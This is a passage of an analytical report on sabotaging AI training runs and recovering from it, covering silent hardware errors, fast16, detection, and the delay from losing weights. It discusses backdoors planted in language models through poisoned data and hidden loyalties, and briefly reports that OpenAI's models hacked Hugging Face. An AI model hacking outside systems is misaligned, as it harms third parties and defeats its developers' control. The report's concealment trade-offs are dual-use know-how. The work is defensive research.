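Flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles the number. Flipping the highest, where *j* is 7, multiplies it by 2 to the power of 128. A weight of 0.01 would become about 3 followed by 36 zeros and would swamp every other number it was added to. Changing that one bit, out of 16 trillion in a model with a trillion weights, would probably make the model produce nonsense at once. Flipping the lowest of the seven digit bits changes a weight by less than 1%, and nobody would notice one such change.

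The first kind of damage is severe but obvious, and the second is invisible but harmless. A saboteur needs to make enough changes to worsen the model, but not so many that someone investigates.

Xia and colleagues found that the size of the immediate disturbance poorly predicts the lasting harm. They trained two small language models, with 135 million and 124 million weights. At 1% of the training steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers that one part of the model was calculating on one chip. They compared the loss with that of undisturbed runs.

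Errors in most parts of the model's forward calculation, which produces its predictions, raised the loss sharply, but later training gradually undid the harm. Errors in the calculation that decides which earlier words the model draws on raised the loss only modestly at the time but left the largest difference at the end of training. Errors in the gradients did similar harm almost wherever they occurred. In larger models, with roughly 0.6 and 1 billion weights, frequent errors made training fail unless the researchers protected it.

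The experiment by Xia and colleagues is the best of these for judging whether training can end with a worse model without an obvious alarm. It is limited as evidence about sabotage because they flipped bits at random to imitate faulty chips. They also measured the lasting effect in the loss, which does not show how many test questions the model would get wrong.

### Chips already make silent errors

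Silent hardware errors occur regularly in large training runs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report that such errors caused six unplanned interruptions during a 54-day period of Llama 3 training, which is one every nine days and about 1.4% of all unplanned interruptions. Google estimated that a silent error would affect the training of its Gemini models every week or two.

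At the same error rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have had about 37 such interruptions in 54 days, or about two every three days. This estimate is rough because chips differ in quality. Both companies' figures may also not reflect the total number of errors, since Meta's count might leave out errors that never caused an interruption.

*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* also cites Meta's finding that silent errors affect about one in a thousand machines in its fleet. If the Llama 3 cluster had eight chips per server and was typical of that fleet, about two of its 2,048 servers would have had such errors.

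Storage can corrupt data too. In 2007 the physics laboratory CERN wrote about 97 petabytes over six months and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted. At that rate a 12-terabyte checkpoint would contain about 15 kilobytes of bad data on average. Xia and colleagues note that modern storage usually adds check codes that catch such faults. The codes would not catch a file that an intruder altered and saved in the normal way, because the system would compute a new, valid code for it.

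Few silent errors produce obviously impossible results. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent faults in a data-centre chip, using more than three million hours of simulator time. Only 1.01% of the silent errors gave an infinite value or "not a number", the result a computer reports for an invalid calculation, so an alarm that looked only for these values would have missed the other 99%.

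Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests for silent errors, then trained identical models on a faulty and a healthy server at the same time. At worst, the errors changed the gradient by 5.1% of its size. During training from scratch, the loss on every faulty server was almost identical to that on the healthy one, although the weights slowly drifted apart.

The drift did not necessarily make the models worse. Ma and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B, an openly released model, further on question-answering tasks. On one called CosmosQA, the model trained on the healthy server answered 90.8% of questions correctly, and most models trained on faulty servers scored within one percentage point of it. Their answers differed from the healthy model's on up to about 6% of questions. Changing the random order of the training data on a healthy server had about the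 same effect.

In one exception, the loss shot up on a faulty server near the end of the CosmosQA training, and the finished model got every question wrong. Similar spikes earlier in training on other servers did no lasting harm, because the models had time to recover. A few hardware errors can therefore ruin a model, but anyone who tested this one would notice the damage.

These experiments covered one server at a time, while a large run spreads its calculations over thousands. Ma and colleagues expect the effect may differ in longer runs and larger models. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), which simulated intermittent chip faults, warns that even isolated errors can disrupt training or lower a model's quality.

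### Does unpredictable training hide sabotage?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that training runs are not exactly repeatable and their results are hard to predict, which gives cover to many cyberattacks. These are separate claims, and the evidence that results are hard to predict is much stronger than the evidence that runs cannot be repeated exactly.

Random variation between runs can be very small. When Xia and colleagues repeated their undisturbed runs, the final loss differed by no more than 0.0005 for either model, and the largest difference at any single step was about 0.009. Sabotage that stayed within that range would do the developer very little harm.

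Some developers can remove the variation entirely. Ma and colleagues used software that fixed the order of every calculation, so all their healthy servers produced exactly the same results and any difference had to come from a fault.

Test scores show more random variation. In the same study, changing the order of the training data moved the model's score by 1.3 percentage points on CosmosQA, 1.6 on a mathematics test and 2.5 on a science test. A saboteur could hide a loss of one or two points on a single test within that variation. A ten-point loss would be far outside it, and so would smaller losses on many tests at once.

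However, a company usually trains its largest model once, with a new design and new data, so it has no identical run to compare it with. If the result is disappointing, the most likely explanation is that the new design worked less well than hoped. An accidental flaw in Muon, a popular optimizer, shows how much ability a developer can lose in this way.

Clark reports in *Import AI 457*, a newsletter on AI research, that the company Tilde Research found Muon can permanently disable some of a model's neurons, the units that make up its layers. By step 500 of training, more than a quarter of the neurons were effectively dead. Tilde then built a replacement, Aurora, and compared the two on models with 1.1 billion weights.

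Aurora reached a loss of 2.26, against 2.31 for Muon, and scored 10 points higher on a broad test of knowledge. Tilde had an interest in showing that its own optimizer was better, but a researcher at another company found that Aurora also did better on a smaller model. The flaw did not crash training, and a developer who had used only Muon would have had no better result to compare theirs with. The 0.05 difference in loss was about a hundred times the variation between Xia and colleagues' repeated runs. That comparison is rough because the models were different, but randomness would not have hidden the flaw from someone who had trained with both optimizers.

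Hardware errors provide a second kind of cover, because engineers already expect some odd results. This cover is weaker if the attacker needs to cause many errors. If a run normally has six silent-error interruptions in 54 days, and they occur independently, the chance of twelve or more in that time is about 2%. Engineers can also replace the servers that give wrong results, and if the errors continue on the new servers, a broken chip is no longer a good explanation.

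The cover claim is therefore strongest when an attacker lowers the quality of a new kind of model from the start, and much weaker when the attacker alters a run whose earlier progress the developer has recorded.

### fast16

The tool fast16, which falsifies calculations, became public in April 2026. The security company SentinelOne's report *fast16* (2026) dates the tool's main parts to July and August 2005 from file timestamps. An attacker can forge timestamps, but one part does not run on Windows 7 or later, which fits an early date.

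fast16 watched for particular programs as Windows read them from the disk and altered the instructions in memory, so that the programs calculated wrong results. It also copied itself to other computers on the same network. SentinelOne points out that checking the result on a separate system would have exposed the sabotage, but another infected computer would probably have given the same wrong answer.

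SentinelOne could not confirm which programs fast16 targeted. It checked a large collection of old software against fast16's rules for recognising programs, and fewer than ten files matched two or more. The best matches were engineering programs, including LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions.

Symantec's *Fast16*, a later analysis, confirmed that LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN, were targets. Two of the three tampering methods acted only on simulations of high explosives, after the material reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Symantec says uranium reaches that density only under the shock of an implosion, and concludes that the attackers were almost certainly trying to disrupt nuclear weapons research.

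The LS-DYNA method was also a compromise between damage and concealment. It reduced the calculated pressure gradually as density rose, at a rate that would have left 1% of the true value at a density of 60. In Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the physicist David Albright said that engineers would probably not have found a reduction of 1% to 5% unusual. If the decline was linear, the reduction would have passed 5% at a density of about 31.5 and reached about 10% at 33.

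Symantec found that the attackers added support for an older version of the software after adding support for a newer one, possibly because engineers had gone back to the older version when their results looked wrong. Nobody has established whether the engineers ever discovered fast16 or how much time they lost.

We can only infer who built fast16, whom it targeted and whether anyone used it. Albright and other experts who spoke to Zero Day named Iran as the target because of the date and the focus on uranium, although Albright could not exclude North Korea or Syria. The evidence that the United States, Israel or an ally built fast16 comes largely from a leaked list in which the American National Security Agency told its operators to ignore the program if they found it. The list also suggests that someone used the program.

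Fast16 and Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, were probably in development at about the same time. SentinelOne says fast16 came at least five years earlier, but it appears to be counting to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Zero Day disputes the five-year gap because Stuxnet's operators had registered internet addresses for it by November 2005 and installed it in Iran in 2007.

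fast16 is good evidence that a capable state can build a tool to falsify specialised calculations and keep it out of public view for two decades. It is weaker evidence that the same method would work on a large AI model. The attackers wrote rules for up to ten versions of two commercial programs, whereas an AI company often writes much of its own training software and changes it frequently. The engineers running the simulations also could not easily check them against a real nuclear explosion. An AI company can take its model to another computer and test whether it answers questions correctly.

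### Lower ability, hidden behaviour and the cost of finding out

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect because the developer can measure performance and run standard tests. They think the most serious long-term threat is hidden loyalties, where a model works for an attacker across many situations without a trigger, but they do not think current models are capable of such scheming.

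They are probably right about altered files, since a developer can compare the model with its own earlier results. The Muon case is a reason to doubt that they are right about sabotage of a whole training run, because tests measure how well the model performs, not how well it should have performed. Banerjee and Aarne's report does not cover bugs planted in training software, although they consider such attacks quite plausible.

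A backdoor can leave ordinary test scores unchanged. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. An outsider could publish such documents online in the hope that a developer would collect them, but could not be sure that they would get past the developer's filters. In another experiment they cite, researchers told a language model exactly how an attack worked, but it still failed to remove the poisoned training examples.

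A backdoor does not by itself stop a rival from building a capable model, so a state that wanted only delay would gain little unless the rival found it and went back to an earlier checkpoint. Suppose an attacker wastes 5% of the computing in a 90-day training run from day 10 onward. If nobody notices, the developer loses the equivalent of four days. If the developer finds out on day 70 and goes back to the checkpoint from day 10, it loses 60 days.

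If the developer were confident that the attacker had only slowed the training, it could fix the software and continue without going back to an earlier checkpoint, perhaps after checking that the loss was falling normally again. A suspected backdoor would be much harder to dismiss, because the developer would be continuing with a model that might still contain it.

Zero Day reports that Stuxnet continued to hinder Iran's nuclear programme after its discovery, because engineers lost confidence in their computers and equipment. A developer that could not tell when an attacker first got in might similarly struggle to decide which checkpoints to trust.

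## Detecting corruption and returning to a clean checkpoint

A developer that suspects tampering needs to know when the damage began, because that determines which checkpoint it can go back to. It can check its files, monitor training, test the model, repeat some calculations and read its own records. A careful attacker could get past any one of these checks.

### Fingerprints and signatures

The quickest test for corruption is to compare a file's digital fingerprint with the recorded one. An intruder who can edit both the file and the record could make them match, so developers can also add a digital signature, a code that others can check but cannot forge without the developer's secret key.

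Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the models that serve customers with reference fingerprints, and keeping a signed record of each checkpoint, including its data sources, settings and test results. These measures would catch someone who swapped a file after the developer signed it. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the file has not changed since the fingerprint was taken, not that it was sound at that point. A training system that signs checkpoints automatically will also sign damaged ones.

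Weights change at every training step, so there is no fixed reference to check them against, but a developer can record a fingerprint of each step. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues did this in *OPEN-1B* (2026) for a model with 1.6 billion weights, fingerprinting the data, weights, optimizer state and gradients. They restarted the run from earlier checkpoints several times and compared the fingerprints of the repeated steps with the earlier ones each time. Fingerprinting took about six seconds a step, or 21% of the time on a cluster of 48 chips. They expect to remove most of this overhead by computing the fingerprints on the AI chips.

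### Watching the loss

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* simulated chip faults, some of which raised the overall size of the gradient from about 2 to between 100 and 10^19. Any alarm would catch such a jump. Most faults left the loss close to normal, but the weights still drifted from those of an undisturbed run. Some small spikes in the loss looked just like those in healthy training.

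In the same experiments, recomputing the latest step as soon as an alarm went off limited the harm. Xia and colleagues also built a method to detect and repair random chip errors. It slowed training by 1.65% on one model and 6.76% on another. Both methods run on the training cluster, so an intruder who controlled the training software could switch them off.

Slow damage is harder to detect. In Donaghy and colleagues' run, the average training loss rose from 2.56 to 2.66 between 150 billion and 250 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) because the mix of training text varied. That variation would have hidden the Muon flaw's 0.05 difference. Over the same period, the loss on a fixed set of text that the model had not trained on fell steadily from 2.65 to 2.61. Loss on a fixed set is therefore a much better way to detect slow damage, but only for someone who knows how fast it should fall.

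### Capability tests

Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to test the model automatically at every checkpoint. This should catch a large loss of ability, but small losses can be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which identical training runs differed by up to 2.9% in overall accuracy and by up to 52.4% in accuracy on a single category. A sudden weakness in one subject is therefore, by itself, poor evidence of sabotage.

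Tests that only look at a model's answers are also unlikely to find a backdoor, because the testers would have to happen to use its trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think examining the weights and the model's internal calculations can often find backdoors that these tests miss. But this is expensive for a very large model, and an attacker could design a backdoor to evade the known methods.

### Recomputing a stretch of training

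A developer can check the training itself by loading a checkpoint on machines the intruder could not have reached, repeating the training steps that followed it with the same data, and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. This can expose altered training software or chips that produced wrong results, which a fingerprint of the saved file cannot.

Two runs that nobody has tampered with often differ as well. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 32-bit format. Adding a millionth to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives zero, but subtracting the 100 million before adding the millionth gives a millionth. AI chips split long sums among many units working at once, and the order in which the units finish can vary from run to run.

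An auditor who correctly repeats a correct computation may get a different result, as *Hawkeye* (2026) points out. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the training of published models. The starting weights and data order matched exactly, but two runs with the same random seed still drifted apart.

Exact recomputation has improved quickly. *Verde* (2025) guaranteed identical results only for programs running on a single chip, and in some set-ups it added 300% to the training time of a small model. Donaghy and colleagues trained their model on 48 chips over about a month, and anyone can now repeat any step exactly on one machine, including one with an ordinary processor or an Apple chip. Repeating the whole run on one of the original chips would take roughly three years, so the team proposes sharing the steps among many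 volunteers.

In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips and got identical weights and optimizer states. With ordinary software, the losses on the two makes of chip differed from the start, typically by about 1% and at one step by 20%. Differences that large could easily hide sabotage. Their method also gave identical results when they changed the number and arrangement of chips during a run, which would help a developer check its work on whatever machines were left after an attack.

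The table shows how much longer a run that normally takes 90 days would take with exact training, if the slowdowns measured on small clusters also applied to a large one. The figure for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training software, comes from Rhyner and colleagues.

| Method | Where a repeat gives identical results | Reported slowdown | Length of a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | The same kind of NVIDIA chips in the same arrangement | 2% | 92 days |
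| CertiSum (Rhyner and colleagues) | AMD and NVIDIA chips, in several arrangements | 11.8–60.5% on larger inputs | 101–144 days |
| OPEN-1B (Donaghy and colleagues) | NVIDIA chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors | 5.2–6.8 times as long | 468–612 days |

Few companies would accept the slowdown in the last row. It was part of the reason Donaghy and colleagues trained on a tenth as much text as a comparable model. The 2% in the first row is tolerable, but the developer would need the same kind of cluster to repeat the work.

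Individual parts of the calculation can slow down more. Qiang and colleagues found that a widely used program for one part of training ran up to 37.9% slower in its repeatable mode, and they recovered some of that speed by reordering the work. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites matrix multiplication, which makes up much of the work of running a model, losing about 20% of its speed.

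Some leading developers already make their training repeatable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model, describes software that gives exactly repeatable results with minimal slowdown, which helps trace the causes of spikes in the loss. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, call repeatable training increasingly standard in industry. They mean repeats on the same system, so this doesn't show that companies can check their runs on different hardware.

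Later training, in which a model learns from its own answers, is harder to repeat because the system also has to generate the same answers again. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the first software to do this reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and another team cut the loss to about 34%.

A developer can check for corruption by recomputing only a small part of its training. Suppose it repeats 15 minutes of training a day, starting from a checkpoint saved at a random time, which adds about 1% to the computing. At 28 seconds a step, as in most of Donaghy and colleagues' run, that covers 32 steps. If an attacker is corrupting a random 5% of steps, the chance of catching at least one is 81% on the first day and 96% by the second. An attacker who corrupted a single step in the whole run would escape detection 99% of the time. The random timing matters because an attacker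 who knew which stretch the developer would repeat could avoid corrupting it.

Recomputation also repeats any damage in the inputs. If the attacker poisoned the training data or planted a bug in the official copy of the training software, both runs would contain the same damage and their results would match.

### Records of every change

With good records, a developer can date the damage without any testing. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging who approved a model's release, which tests it went through, and every change to the training data. They suggest that a developer might also store the weights before and after each training step, along with the step's gradients, optimizer state and data, though they acknowledge that this would create a storage problem. For the trillion-weight model described earlier, saving a 12-terabyte checkpoint at each of 80,000 steps would take 960 petabytes.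 A 32-byte fingerprint of each step would take less than 3 megabytes in total. The developer could not restore a model from the fingerprints, but could use them to check whether a recomputed step matches the original.

Records must be stored where an intruder can't reach them, because attackers often destroy them, as they did at the Polish wind and solar farms. An intruder using a real administrator's account would also leave entries that looked legitimate.

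### Finding the last clean checkpoint

Suppose a developer saves one checkpoint a day and discovers on day 64 that the newest is damaged. If the damage entered just after the day 44 checkpoint and persists, the first 44 checkpoints are clean and the last 20 are damaged. Testing the checkpoint in the middle of the remaining range then halves that range each time, so six tests are enough to find the last clean one.

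| Test | Day of checkpoint | Result | Possible days for the last clean checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | Clean | 32 to 63 |
| 2 | 48 | Damaged | 32 to 47 |
| 3 | 40 | Clean | 40 to 47 |
| 4 | 44 | Clean | 44 to 47 |
| 5 | 46 | Damaged | 44 to 45 |
| 6 | 45 | Damaged | 44 |

If each test takes half a day, the search takes three days, compared with 32 days to test every checkpoint in turn. The developer loses the 20 days of training since day 44. If the whole investigation, including the search, takes five days and the cluster stands idle, the total delay is 25 days. The developer also has to remove whatever caused the damage, or the repeated training will go wrong in the same way.

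A single wrong test result can make the search end at the wrong checkpoint. If the developer had mistaken the day 32 checkpoint for a damaged one, the search would have ended at day 31, and the developer would have lost 13 more days of good training. If it had mistaken the day 48 checkpoint for a clean one, it would have resumed from a damaged model. If each test had a 5% chance of error, all six would be right only 74% of the time. Repeating the tests helps with random errors but not with a backdoor that the tests cannot detect.

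Halving also fails if the damage fades, as it can when an attacker alters only the optimizer state. It does not work for recomputation either, because recomputation checks the training between two checkpoints. If an attacker altered a single step, only the stretch containing that step would give a different result, so the developer would have to repeat every stretch, although separate groups of machines could do this at the same time.

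### When the clean checkpoint has expired

If the developer in this example kept checkpoints for less than 20 days, it would have no clean checkpoint left and would have to start the run over. The table adds the five days of investigation to the training the developer would have to repeat.

| Backups kept | Restart from | Training to repeat | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily for 30 days | Day 44 | 20 days | 25 days |
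| Daily for 21 days, deletions stopped on discovery | Day 44 | 20 days | 25 days |
| Daily for 21 days, deletions continue | The beginning | 64 days | 69 days |
| Daily for 14 days | The beginning | 64 days | 69 days |
| Daily for 14 days, plus one a week for the whole run | Day 42 | 22 days | 27 days |

With a 21-day window, the clean checkpoint is 20 days old on the day of discovery and would expire while staff were still investigating. Staff should therefore stop all automatic deletions and extend the locks on immutable backups before testing anything. A developer with a short window should also test its oldest backup first, since that one test would show whether it had any clean checkpoint left.

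### The cost of doubt

A developer that cannot prove a checkpoint is clean may discard a sound one. Suppose an intruder entered the cluster on day 10 but did no damage until day 44, and the logs show the entry but not whether anything changed before day 44. On day 64, a cautious developer would go back to the day 10 checkpoint and lose 54 days of training instead of 20, including 34 days of sound work.

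False alarms can also delay a run. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) explains that checks on ordinary rounded arithmetic need a tolerance, and that a tighter tolerance catches more errors but causes more false alarms. If one step in a thousand set off a false alarm, a run of 80,000 steps would have 80. Repeating a 28-second step after each alarm would add less than 40 minutes in total, but stopping for three hours each time would add ten days. The paper's proposed check uses exact whole-number arithmetic, which needs no tolerance, and identifies the chip at fault. This would help engineers tell a failing chip from sabotage, though only for the parts of training that use whole numbers.

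How strongly a developer should suspect corruption before going back to an earlier checkpoint depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. On day 64 of a 90-day run, returning to day 44 means repeating 20 days of training. If the developer carried on and learned on day 90 that the model was damaged, it would have to repeat 46 days. If only time mattered, it should go back when it thinks the chance of damage is above 20/46, or about 43%. But a hidden backdoor could do much more harm than a delay. If the developer considered releasing a model with a backdoor as bad as losing 400 days, it should go back at a 5% chance. An attacker might create that much suspicion by leaving traces of a break-in without altering anything.

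Exact recomputation can remove some of this doubt. Repeating 15 minutes of training from each of the 34 daily checkpoints from day 10 to day 43 would take the cluster eight and a half hours. If every result matched the original run, sustained tampering with the training software in that period would be very unlikely, and the developer could more safely restart from day 44. The developer would still have to rule out poisoned data by other means.

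## How long losing the weights would delay a well-funded project

A developer that still has a clean checkpoint can resume from it and repeat a few days or weeks of training. Without one, it has to train the model again from the start, which would probably take a well-funded company several months because much of what it bought for the original training would survive an attack on the files.

### What the developer would still have

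The table lists what would normally remain if attackers destroyed every copy of a new model, including its checkpoints. No developer has publicly reported such a loss, so the last column is a rough judgement.

| What remains | How it helps | If the attack destroyed it too |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, power and cooling | Training can restart once the systems are safe | The developer needs another site, which could take months |
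| Training software | Engineers can run the same recipe again | They piece it together from their own machines or rewrite it |
| Training data | Nobody has to collect and filter it again | Weeks of work, and some licensed or specially written data may be hard to replace |
| Records of experiments | Researchers know which settings worked | They repeat some experiments |
| Staff | They have done it once already | Experienced people are the hardest to replace |
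| Older models | They keep customers served and help write code | The developer uses a rival's model or a published one |
| Saved answers from the lost model | They can help train its replacement | Little effect, since the developer can repeat the run without them |

The records are valuable because the final training run accounts for a small part of a model's cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' total spending on computing for research and development with the cost of the final runs for their released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, which is also Chinese. Much of the rest went on experiments, generating training data and training unreleased models. A developer that has lost only the weights does not have to repeat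 the failed experiments.

Three companies are a small sample, and Denain and Wu stress the wide margins of error, but the figures give a rough idea of how much longer the delay would be if a company lost all its knowledge as well as the weights. At OpenAI's ratio, redoing all the research would take about ten times the chip time of the final run, so a two-month run would become more than twenty months of work on the same cluster. That is close to an upper limit, because the staff would remember most of what they had learned.

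### The delay formula

The delay has three parts:

$$\text{delay} = \text{time to secure the systems} + \frac{\text{lost computation}}{\text{available computation per day}} + \text{time for later training and testing}$$

The lost computation is the number of arithmetic operations the developer has to repeat. The computation available per day is the number of chips, times the useful operations each chip does per second, times the 86,400 seconds in a day.

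A cluster of 200,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would need about 72 days to repeat a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations. This assumes each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 6.9 × 10^24 a day for the whole cluster. The same cluster could repeat a run of 2 × 10^25 operations, about as many as GPT-4 needed, in about three days.

A reasonable guess is that securing the systems would take ten days, judging by the recoveries at Maersk and Kyivstar. A developer might choose to wait longer. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the company Hugging Face.

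Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, where chips work slowly because the model has to generate the answers it learns from. Denain and Wu assume chips reach only 5% to 20% of their peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. If later training needs a tenth as many operations as the main run and the chips reach 10% of peak, it takes 29 days. Adding two weeks for testing gives a total delay of 10 + 72 + 29 + 14 = 125 days, or about four months. This total may count some work twice, since published estimates of a model's training computation often include the later stages.

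### Checking the inputs

The larger example matches Grok 4, which the company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that training Grok 4 took 5.0 × 10^26 operations but labels the figure speculative. It estimates 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4.

The least certain input is how fast the chips run in practice. The assumed 4 × 10^14 operations per second is about 40% of an H100's peak speed. Denain and Wu use 15% to 35% for main training runs, but their range is for the H800, a version of the chip with slower memory and links. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply a higher share, 57% of peak. It estimates that the run used 246 million H100-hours, or 51 days on 200,000 chips.

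| Share of peak speed | Where the figure comes from | Time to repeat 5 × 10^26 operations on 200,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | Implied by Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 | 51 days |
| 40% | The example above | 72 days |
| 35% | Top of Denain and Wu's range | 84 days |
| 15% | Bottom of Denain and Wu's range | 195 days |

Epoch AI warns that its Grok 4 figures rest largely on vague public statements by xAI, so 57% may be too high. An H100 cluster whose engineers had already completed the same run would probably do better than 15%. The plausible range is therefore about 50 to 90 days.

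A separate estimate is shorter. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month in December 2025. At that rate, a run the size of Grok 4's would take 31 days. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the time for a Grok 4-sized run to about three days.

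Documented training runs have mostly lasted two or three months. Lee reports that OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4. The largest Llama 3.1 model needed 3.8 × 10^25 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, which the formula converts to 67 days on Meta's 16,384 chips. That is close to the 54 days covered by Meta's record of interruptions, so the assumed speed seems about right.

Epoch AI finds that training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.2 each year since 2010. It argues that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, because chips and methods keep improving and past some point a developer does better to wait and start later. It expects the leading developers to reach that limit around 2027.

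The models that a state would most want to delete are probably larger than Grok 4. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, although Grok 4 was still the largest known run a year after its release. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would take a year on 200,000 chips but only 72 days on a million, and a developer would not start one without a cluster that could finish it in a reasonable time. The length of the original run is therefore a better guide to the delay than the amount of computation. Repeating a run on the same cluster should take no longer than the first time, and usually less, because the engineers have already fixed the problems that interrupted it.

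### Better methods make a repeat cheaper

By the time a developer has lost a model, researchers will have found cheaper ways to train one as good. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much cheaper. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into one scale of ability, *C*, and related it to training computation, *F*:

$$C = k \log F + b$$

Here *k* is how much ability extra computation buys, and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in size but use the same methods. The computation needed to reach a given ability then falls each year by a factor of

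$$e^{\Delta b / k} = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The estimate is very uncertain. The factor could be anywhere from 1 (no improvement) to 50, depending on which Llama family *k* comes from. The table applies all three figures to the 72-day run.

| Time since the developer settled the lost model's design | No improvement | Six times cheaper a year | Fifty times cheaper a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 72 days | 46 days | 27 days |
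| 6 months | 72 days | 30 days | 10 days |
| 12 months | 72 days | 12 days | 1 day |

A brand-new model probably belongs in the first two rows, because its design dates from before the run began. A developer in a hurry might still choose the old recipe, which it knows will work, over a cheaper one that needs testing.

Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in January 2026, scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of many tests, while Grok 4 had scored 147.4 six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about 1/86 of its estimate for Grok 4. The 200,000-chip cluster could do that in less than a day. Errors in the estimates may explain part of the difference, and models with similar scores may not be equally useful.

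Companies behind the leaders also have an advantage, because they can see what works and train on the leading models' answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models for this purpose. A developer that had lost a model could likewise train a new one on the old model's saved answers, if the attackers had not deleted them and its customer agreements allowed it.

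### What a repeat takes from the next model

Money would not be the main obstacle to retraining a lost model. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million. That is about 1% of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spending on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Chip time is scarcer, because the developer needs the cluster for other work. Suppose it trains a new model every six months, with 72 days of cluster time for training and the other 111 for experiments. If it retrains a lost model and still starts the next one on schedule, it loses 72 of those 111 days, about two-thirds of its time for experiments. It could instead skip the lost model, but then it would have no new model to sell or use in its own research until the next one was ready.

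The delay would vary between companies. The table is based on Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power that five developers used in December 2025, measured in H100s, and on the assumption that each would put a quarter of it into repeating the training run.

| Developer | Computing power, in H100s | Time to repeat 5 × 10^26 operations with a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 33 days |
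| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 37 days |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 49 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 58 days |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 94 days |

These estimates are very uncertain, and the one for Google DeepMind ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million. A quarter of a company's chips may also be spread over several sites, and training one model across distant sites is harder than training it in a single cluster. But the companies have grown since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

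OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between research and serving customers, so it had roughly 870,000 H100s' worth for research. Repeating a 72-day training run on 200,000 chips would use less than 5% of that research capacity over a year. The loss would set the company back without stopping its other work.

### When the lost model was doing research

Leading developers now use their own models to write software and run experiments, so losing a model can slow the work of replacing it. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, all about its own staff and product.

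According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its software in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

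By August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) explains that this means doing most of a task from start to finish while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share was under 1% in February and that Claude did none of the measured work without human involvement. People still choose most of the research directions.

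There are good reasons to discount these figures. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a staff survey. It concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. The last problem also affects the March poll. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that scored highest on its index, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

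Even if the gains are real, the developer would lose only the difference between the newest model and the next best one it could use. If researchers are *m* times as productive with the newest model and *n* times as productive with the fallback, then over a delay of *D* days they lose the equivalent of

$$D \left(1 - \frac{n}{m}\right)$$

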